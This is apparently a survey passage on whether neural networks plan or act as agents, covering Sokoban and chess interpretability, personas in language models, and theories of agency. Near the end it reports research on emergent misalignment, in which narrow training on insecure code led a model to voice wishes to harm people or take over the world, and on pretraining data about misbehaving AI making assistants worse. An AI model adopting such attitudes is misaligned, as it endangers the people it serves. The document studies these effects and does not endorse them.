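Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, both of which are often called "planning". A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found strong evidence that their DRC(3,3) network had plans, but very little that it searched.

One of their probes predicted the direction of at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They then tested several probes on difficult standard levels by changing the network's memory and checking whether its actions changed to match. The prediction score below is out of 100.

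| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Changes that worked | Changes that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a change as successful if any of the alternative directions or choices worked. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the network often resisted changes that would have left a box stuck. The probe for the next box predicted well but had little effect on behaviour, which shows why prediction alone is weak evidence.

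The low score for the player's direction seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' 98.8% success rate, but the difference in levels may explain this. Bush and colleagues changed the player's route on the way to the boxes, while in the standard levels the player is already pushing a box during many of the moves. Later work by the same group found that the network's plan for the player matters only when the player is not pushing a box.

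Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Holding the player still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, as we would expect if the circles gave the network more time to plan. Extra time helped most on levels where placing the first box too soon would block the others. Without the extra time, the network placed that box about four steps too early.

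The researchers looked for, but did not find, a record of how good each plan was. The time the network needed also did not match the number of positions a standard search algorithm examined. They concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. Failing to find such a record is weak evidence against search, because the network could store it in a form the probes cannot detect.

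### The circuit that extends paths

A probe shows where a plan is stored but not how the network constructs it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of them hold planned paths and can be read without a probe. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right.

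The network constructs a path as follows:

1. Filters that read the board start short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Other filters extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker filters add turns, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extending filters carry these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
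4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Several experiments support this account. Erasing the information that the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the network normally settled on one. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

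The researchers also used their account of how the network plans to change what it could do. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and they expected stronger extending filters to keep longer paths stable. Multiplying those filters by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. This is better evidence than another accurate probe, because the change followed from an explanation of how the network computes its plan. The explanation is still partial, since 21 channels had no clear role.

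Changing the path channels directly also worked better than using probes. It succeeded in 53.2% of cases for the player's movement, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that searches for plans that score well on an internal goal. Its filters encode where each push moves a box, and it drops blocked routes. But its path channels do not record a path's length, even though training penalized every step. The network usually favors shorter paths, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner. It plans in the sense that it predicts the results of actions and keeps those that lead to a goal, but the case is much weaker if planning also requires giving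 each complete plan a value before choosing.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs normally combine a network with a separate search through possible moves. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) instead trained a transformer on a chess engine's evaluations, and it played strongly without a separate search. Such a network might look ahead internally, or it might have learned a very large number of heuristics.

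Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They used only its policy network, a 15-layer transformer that takes one position and assigns a probability to each legal move. Without external search, the network reached a rating over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has no recurrence, so any look-ahead must happen within a single pass through the layers.

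The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle had one winning line of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. In one example, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White checkmates with a rook.

For each puzzle, the researchers slightly altered the position so that a different move was best. They then copied the network's activations for one square from the altered position into its processing of the original. In one of the later layers, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

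One component of the network often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Removing this link, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues present this as proof that learned look-ahead exists, and do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. Their filtering favoured difficult puzzles with sacrifices. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% before filtering, and the results were weaker for the remaining 17%. The evidence also mostly concerns one line of play. A network might represent the third move without comparing it with other moves if it had learned that a certain sacrifice usually leads to a certain checkmate.

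*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addresses part of this objection. It found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and it reports evidence that Leela considers several possible lines. Both behaviors depended heavily on the position.

Even when a network looks ahead, the lookahead may not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each of Leela's layers into move probabilities and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles chosen by the same criteria. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on both sets, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects on the unsolved puzzles.

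The late layers had shifted toward safer moves. Of the puzzles Leela got wrong in this way, 87.3% required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counter the shift, Leela found the winning move in 71.7% of them. All these cases would count as planning if a network only has to contain look-ahead, but not if the look-ahead has to determine the move.

### Task, training target and architecture

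None of these findings establishes an inductive bias toward planning. Leela's policy network learns to reproduce how often a tree search visited each move, so its training data already contain the results of planning. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer also learned from an engine's judgments. The Sokoban networks had no such target, but a network without foresight solves fewer levels and earns less reward, so a simple heuristic doesn't fit the training data as well as a planner does.

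The architecture also suits the task. In Sokoban, a push changes only nearby squares, and the DRC's filters update each square mostly from its neighbours. A filter can extend a path by one square, and each further pass through the layers can reuse it to extend the path again. A network without recurrence needs another copy of the filter in a later layer for each extension. Recurrence may therefore allow a planner to be built with fewer filters. This is a plausible reason for a bias toward planning, but it does not show that training favours the planner.

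A network can also represent plans without recurrence. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. Its plans improved from layer to layer, with box routes clearest around the tenth layer and the player's route around the sixteenth. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box moves from another ResNet about as accurately as from their DRC(3,3), but the ResNet solved only 59.4% of medium levels, while the DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%. The ResNet's plans did not improve with time because it started afresh at every move.

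Planning doesn't require extra passes through the layers either. Bush and colleagues trained one DRC with a single layer that ran nine times per move and another with nine layers that ran once. Both showed signs of planning. The nine-layer network solved more new levels (94.2% against 84.9%) and gained more from thinking time on medium levels (5.3% against 0.8%). That network could still use its memory between moves, so these figures don't isolate the effect of recurrence.

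Results are less clear in a simplified version of Pac-Man, where Bush and colleagues found little sign of the player's whole future route in a DRC. They could decode only which squares the player would visit over the next 16 steps, and the evidence about directions was less certain. They call these results very preliminary and leave open how architecture and environment each contribute to planning.

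There is also too little evidence to say how often training produces a planner. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of their circuit in four more networks trained from other seeds. Finding them in five out of five networks gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 100% for the share of runs that produce them. All five networks had the same architecture and task, so there is no baseline to compare this share with.

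### Separating the causes

A better comparison would use training levels that a planner and a short heuristic solve equally well. In Sokoban, each box could have a clear path to its nearest target, with no way for one box to block another, so "push each box to its nearest target" would always succeed. The researcher would also have to remove the penalty for each step, because otherwise a network that walks in circles to gain time to plan would earn less reward than one that acts at once. In the test levels, filling the nearest target first would block another box.

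One architecture could be DRC(3,3). The other could make the same nine updates per move but use separate filters for each update and keep no memory between moves. Both would also need to be trained on ordinary levels to check that [training can produce a planner](#) at all.

Suppose that 30 of 50 DRC networks avoid the trap, and 10 of 50 others do. If inspection shows that the 40 networks that avoid it plan and the other 60 do not, recurrence creates a bias of 2.6 bits toward planning on this task, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.9. Inspection is needed because a network could also avoid the trap with a different heuristic, such as filling the farthest target first. Since [one network can fit several descriptions](#), the researcher should also run the same tests on networks built by hand to follow such rules.

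To vary the task, the researcher could repeat the experiment with every board's squares shuffled in the same way. The game would be unchanged, but neighbouring squares in the room would no longer be neighbours in the network's memory. If both architectures could still learn to plan on ordinary shuffled levels, but now learned to plan equally often as each other on shuffled levels with a shortcut, recurrence would favour planning only when the network's filters match the layout of the game.

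## Agency copied from human and agent-generated data

Leela's policy network learned to reproduce the results of a tree search, so its look-ahead may come largely from the planning in its training data. The same may be true of agent-like behavior in language models, on a larger scale, because people wrote most of the text they learn from, usually to achieve something. If a model acts like an agent because agents produced its data, does the learning algorithm have a bias toward agency?

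Agency copied from data may not show that a learning algorithm has an inductive bias toward agency, because the data contain the agency and any competent learner would reproduce it. But a learner may either store the agents' responses or infer the goals behind them, and the data may not determine which it does, so an inductive bias could be part of the explanation. The answer might also depend on the stage of training, because a model that has learned from human text supplies the initial weights for later training.

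### When data contain evidence of a goal

Suppose a person who wants to reach the lamp in the corridor records her move for each of the 20 combinations of positions. If the walker were instead an iron ball and the lamp contained a magnet, the ball would roll toward the lamp in all 20 combinations and produce the same dataset. A learner that receives only positions and moves is therefore equally likely to produce any given model from either source.

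Data can therefore come from an agent without containing evidence of agency. The evidence appears only where the person and the ball would behave differently. If something blocks the direct route, the person walks around it, while the ball stays pressed against it. Demonstrations that include detours rule out the ball's behaviour, just as an example with the lamp on the left rules out "always go right". If a model trained on detours takes detours, the data explains much of that behaviour.

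*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that text contains evidence about its writer. In this account, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate, and then produces words. A model that predicts the next word well has to infer something about the writer from the words so far.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some authors believe one set of statements, A, others believe another set, B, and a third group believes everything in both sets, including contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained an LSTM on them without labelling the authors. Of the new articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author from the third group. A probe identified the type of author from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each token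 is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, even an ideal observer would average only 97.9%, because one in 16 authors from the third group would draw all five statements from the same set.

Andreas could also steer the network. When he set its starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time. He doesn't consider the whole network an agent, because its articles contradict one another.

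This encyclopedia's "authors" were random draws by a program, not agents. The network inferred a hidden cause that made some statements more likely than others, and it could presumably have done the same with weather records from three climates. The experiment is good evidence that learners can infer hidden sources, but whether those sources are agents depends on the data. Andreas acknowledges that real authors are far more complicated and that some real text has no intention behind it.

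### A wall the demonstrator never met

To test whether a model has learned a goal or only a set of responses, we need a situation where the two lead to different moves. Suppose a side passage connects the two ends of the corridor, so that going left from cell 1 leads to cell 5. The passage takes ten steps, while the direct route between any two cells takes at most four, so the demonstrator never uses it. The model's input also includes the position of any wall, but none of the demonstrations had one.

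After training, we put a wall between cells 3 and 4, with the walker in cell 3 and the lamp in cell 5. A model that has learned only "move toward the lamp" goes right and is blocked by the wall, while a model that pursues the lamp goes left, because it can reach cell 5 in 12 steps through the passage.

The wall can stand in any of four places, which gives 80 new situations. The two models make opposite moves in the 40 where the wall blocks the direct route, and the same move in the other 40. Both models fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

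A model that pushes against the wall may still have a goal. The demonstrations never showed what walls do, so it may not have learned that they block movement. To address this, we could train every model on separate examples, without a lamp, that show the effect of each move near a wall. The simulation from the first section would still fail the test because it looks only one move ahead. It would predict that "right" leaves the walker two cells from the lamp and "left" puts it three cells away, so it would choose "right". Failing the test could therefore mean either that the model has no goal or that it doesn't look far enough ahead.

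A model that goes left around the wall may be trying to reach the lamp, or it may only be predicting the demonstrator, who would also go left. To tell these apart, we need a situation in which the demonstrator would fail. Suppose the model has learned that she doesn't know about the passage on the left that leads to the lamp. If it is predicting her behaviour, it will go right, but if it is pursuing her goal, it will go left.

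Andreas gives an example of this difference from language. He asked a version of GPT-3 to continue a story about Pat, who is about to watch a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and then added that this was wrong. The model predicted Pat's mistake instead of replacing it with the right answer.

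*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes another way in which copying preferences can differ from pursuing them. Language models often state preferences between outcomes, such as how many lives a policy would save. The researchers tested whether models would produce better work when this helped bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. It made no difference, although the quality of their work did change when the prompt urged them to try hard, gave them a role to play or suggested that the task was harmful. This suggests that the models had learned how people express preferences without learning to act on them, but they may instead not have treated the promised outcomes as real.

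### Changing the data or the learner

Two comparisons can help separate the contributions of the data and the learner. A learner swap trains a different learner on the same data. A data swap keeps the learner but replaces the agents' data with data from a source that has no goals. For a language model, this might mean training on weather records or the output of a physics simulation, followed by the same later training. The replacement should be about as varied and predictable as the original text, because a difference in either could explain the result.

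Some learners have a preference built in. Behavioural cloning fits a rule from situations to moves and doesn't represent the demonstrator's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the moves and can then plan to obtain it. A probabilistic relative called inverse planning calculates

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(moves | goal).

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models how people infer a player's goals and beliefs from the player's actions. A learner that makes such inferences and knows how walls work would find the passage through a wall, even if the demonstrations had no walls. A rule cloned from the same demonstrations might push against the wall, and the difference would come entirely from the learners because the data are the same.

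Inverse planning still depends on its prior. In the original four examples, "reach the lamp" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same moves, so the data don't change their relative probability. Arghal and colleagues, who measured how well a language model pursued a goal on a grid, also point out that inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong if its model of how the demonstrator acts is inaccurate.

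Ordinary neural networks have neither preference built in, so we would have to measure what they do. The invented figures below show the share of runs in which the final model walks around walls in new places.

| | No walls in demonstrations | Some walls in demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 5% | 95% |
| Learner B | 40% | 95% |

Adding walls to the demonstrations makes detours common for both learners, so the detours in the second column come mostly from the data. In the first column, B has a bias of 3.7 bits toward goal pursuit relative to A. "No" and "partly" can therefore both be correct answers for the same pair of learners, depending on what the demonstrations include.

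*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. Goal-directed behaviour therefore doesn't require data from other agents. But as with Sokoban, success at games that reward looking ahead doesn't show a bias toward planning.

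### Storing responses or inferring a character

Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, as it learns to predict text. In their account, later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant that users talk to. They credit several writers with earlier versions of the idea, including Andreas as well as Murray Shanahan and co-authors, who in 2023 described conversations with language models as role play.

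On this view, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This would be expected if the model had inferred that the code's author was malicious, but not if it had only stored responses to coding requests.

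When other researchers changed the prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broad effect disappeared. Marks and colleagues explain that code written on request is no longer evidence of malice. A simpler possible explanation is that the changed prompts taught the network to associate insecure code only with that request.

Evidence from a model's internal activity makes the first explanation more plausible. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after such training, and they could increase or reduce the harmful behaviour by changing that pattern. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

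These results support the answer "partly", because the training examples did not specify how the model should behave in unrelated conversations. But the results are about attitudes and character traits, and a model can express a desire for power without planning to obtain it.

### Habits present before reinforcement learning

When a developer trains a model on human text and then uses reinforcement learning, whether the model's agency counts as learned from data or as part of the inductive bias depends on the training stage. Earlier work on meta-learning showed that initial weights can carry information from one set of tasks into training on another, and ordinary pretraining can do the same.

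In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. The models were about the same size and both did poorly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. The researchers then trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits, and after the same reinforcement learning it matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

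In one control, the examples showed the habits but ended in wrong answers, and Llama did just as well. In another, the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, and Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. The improvement therefore came from the habits rather than from correct answers or longer responses.

Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts. Suppose one model abandons a failed approach in one attempt out of ten, and another in one out of 10,000. Over 4,000 attempts, training would have about 400 chances to reward this habit in the first model and probably none in the second.

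If the learner is the reinforcement learning stage, the comparison between Qwen and Llama is a learner swap, since the models differed but the problems and rewards were the same. The brief training changed only Llama's weights, so its architecture could not have been what limited it. On this view, the habits a model brings from pretraining are part of the learner's inductive bias.

The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected to contain more of these habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. If we count the whole training sequence as the learner, this experiment changed the learner's data, so the improvement is evidence about the text rather than about the learner's bias.

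When Llama began with all four habits, the rewards in reinforcement learning strengthened checking and abandoning failed approaches but weakened the other two. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes such habits more common, even when the rewards are noisy. We would expect this if the rewards mainly brought out habits the model had already learned in pretraining.

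This is strong evidence that earlier data affect which solutions later training can reach. It is weaker evidence about a preference among solutions that fit equally well, because Qwen and the original Llama did not end up equally good at the game. The habits are closer to planning than character traits are, because the models tried combinations and compared each result with a target. Late in training, Qwen often stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

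### Reusing agents learned from text

Marks and colleagues think deep learning probably has an inductive bias toward reusing the characters a model learned in pretraining over developing new goal-directed machinery. A model that can simulate many people pursuing many goals already has most of what it needs to act as an assistant, since assistants are trained to behave as a helpful person might. They compare this reuse with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for several purposes.

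In the first section's terms, the learner here is the later training stage, including the pretrained weights. The criterion is mechanistic because it concerns where goal-directed behaviour comes from. The claim has no measured baseline, and the comparison with evolution is only an analogy. Singh and colleagues' work on copying gives the claim some indirect support, since a network learned to copy much faster when it could reuse a layer that had developed for another solution.

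Marks and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal features mostly kept their meaning after later training. In one, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the later stage. Another found that an activation direction associated with the Assistant already existed in pretrained models, where it seemed to represent helpful human characters. These findings show that later training reuses existing representations, but they don't show that it could have reached an equally good solution without them. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, in which case current methods would overstate how common they are.

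A coin-flip experiment shows an effect of post-training. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to let a coin toss decide whether the task would be a harmless probability problem or planning a mass poisoning. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

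The preference therefore came from later training, and it affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the model has its own preferences and that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show that the model was trying to control the coin, since a tendency to predict welcome outcomes would produce the same results.

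Changing the pretraining data can change which character a model adopts. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) made an assistant behave worse by adding more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data, and better by adding descriptions of good behaviour. Because both kinds of description depict agents, these results are evidence about which goals and character a model adopts, not about whether it becomes an agent at all.

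Anthropic's *persona selection model* states that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" in AI assistants. This default applies to learners that start from human text. To test how far it depends on that text, a researcher could pretrain one model on human writing and another on equally varied data without agents, then give both the same later training until they performed equally well. If the first model was more often goal-directed in new situations, pretraining on human text would have created a bias toward agency in the later stage.

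The effect may not last through much longer training. Marks and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character, though they had not noticed their theory becoming less accurate during 2025. A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* suggested that large amounts of reinforcement learning might instead distort the existing character.

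### Whether training history decides agency

All the tests so far look at what a model does or how it works. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that we should look at how the model learned. On his view, systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, and those trained by supervised learning, which gives the correct output for each input, are not.

His criterion is sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning how much an action contributes to later success. The learning process must use information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and it must tend to improve results over a whole episode. A system that learns to play video games from the score meets this criterion because each move changes what it sees next, while an image classifier fails it because its label for one picture doesn't affect the next one.

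Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate Q of the future reward from each action in each situation, and adjusts it in the direction of

reward + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(current action),

where γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the lamp is in cell 5, reaching it earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each update makes the full adjustment. After one walk from cell 1 to the lamp, only "right" in cell 4 has gained value, and its estimate is 1. The next walk raises "right" in cell 3 to 0.9, the third raises it in cell 2 to 0.81, and the fourth raises it in cell 1 to 0.73. The walker now goes right from cell 1 because that move makes a later reward possible.

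A supervised learner could acquire the same four moves from a list of correct answers. Butlin denies that such a learner is an agent, because its own learning process did not respond to the usefulness of the moves, even though they are in the training data because they are useful. He also denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs during training do not affect their next inputs.

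One objection to explaining agency by history is that two networks could have identical weights and only one of them would be an agent. Butlin accepts this consequence. He compares goals with biological functions, which many philosophers also explain by history. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping. But a network's weights determine what it will do in a new situation, so once we know the weights, knowing how the network got them adds nothing to our predictions.

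Another objection is that agency should depend on what happens when a system acts. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines it as the ability to model what would result from different actions. By that definition, the simulation in the corridor counts as an agent however it came about, and the table does not. Butlin's criterion can classify both the other way, since reinforcement learning could have filled in the table and a programmer could have written the simulation. He replies that accounts based on reasoning in the moment do not easily distinguish the video-game player from the image classifier, because neither reasons much before it responds.

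The distinction between the two kinds of training is also less clear for language models, because they can learn from their input while in use. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, summarizes Butlin's later view that a chatbot without further training is a borderline case of agency, depending on how systematic this learning is. In his view, chatbots tuned by reinforcement learning qualify as agents, with reservations, because the training rewards single responses rather than whole conversations. Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones, clearly qualifies.

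Butlin's 2022 criterion cannot show that one supervised learning algorithm is more biased toward agency than another, because it counts no model trained by supervised learning as an agent, whether the model stores moves or plans a route around a wall. The criterion does distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning, but that difference follows from the training method and can be stated without examining any trained models.
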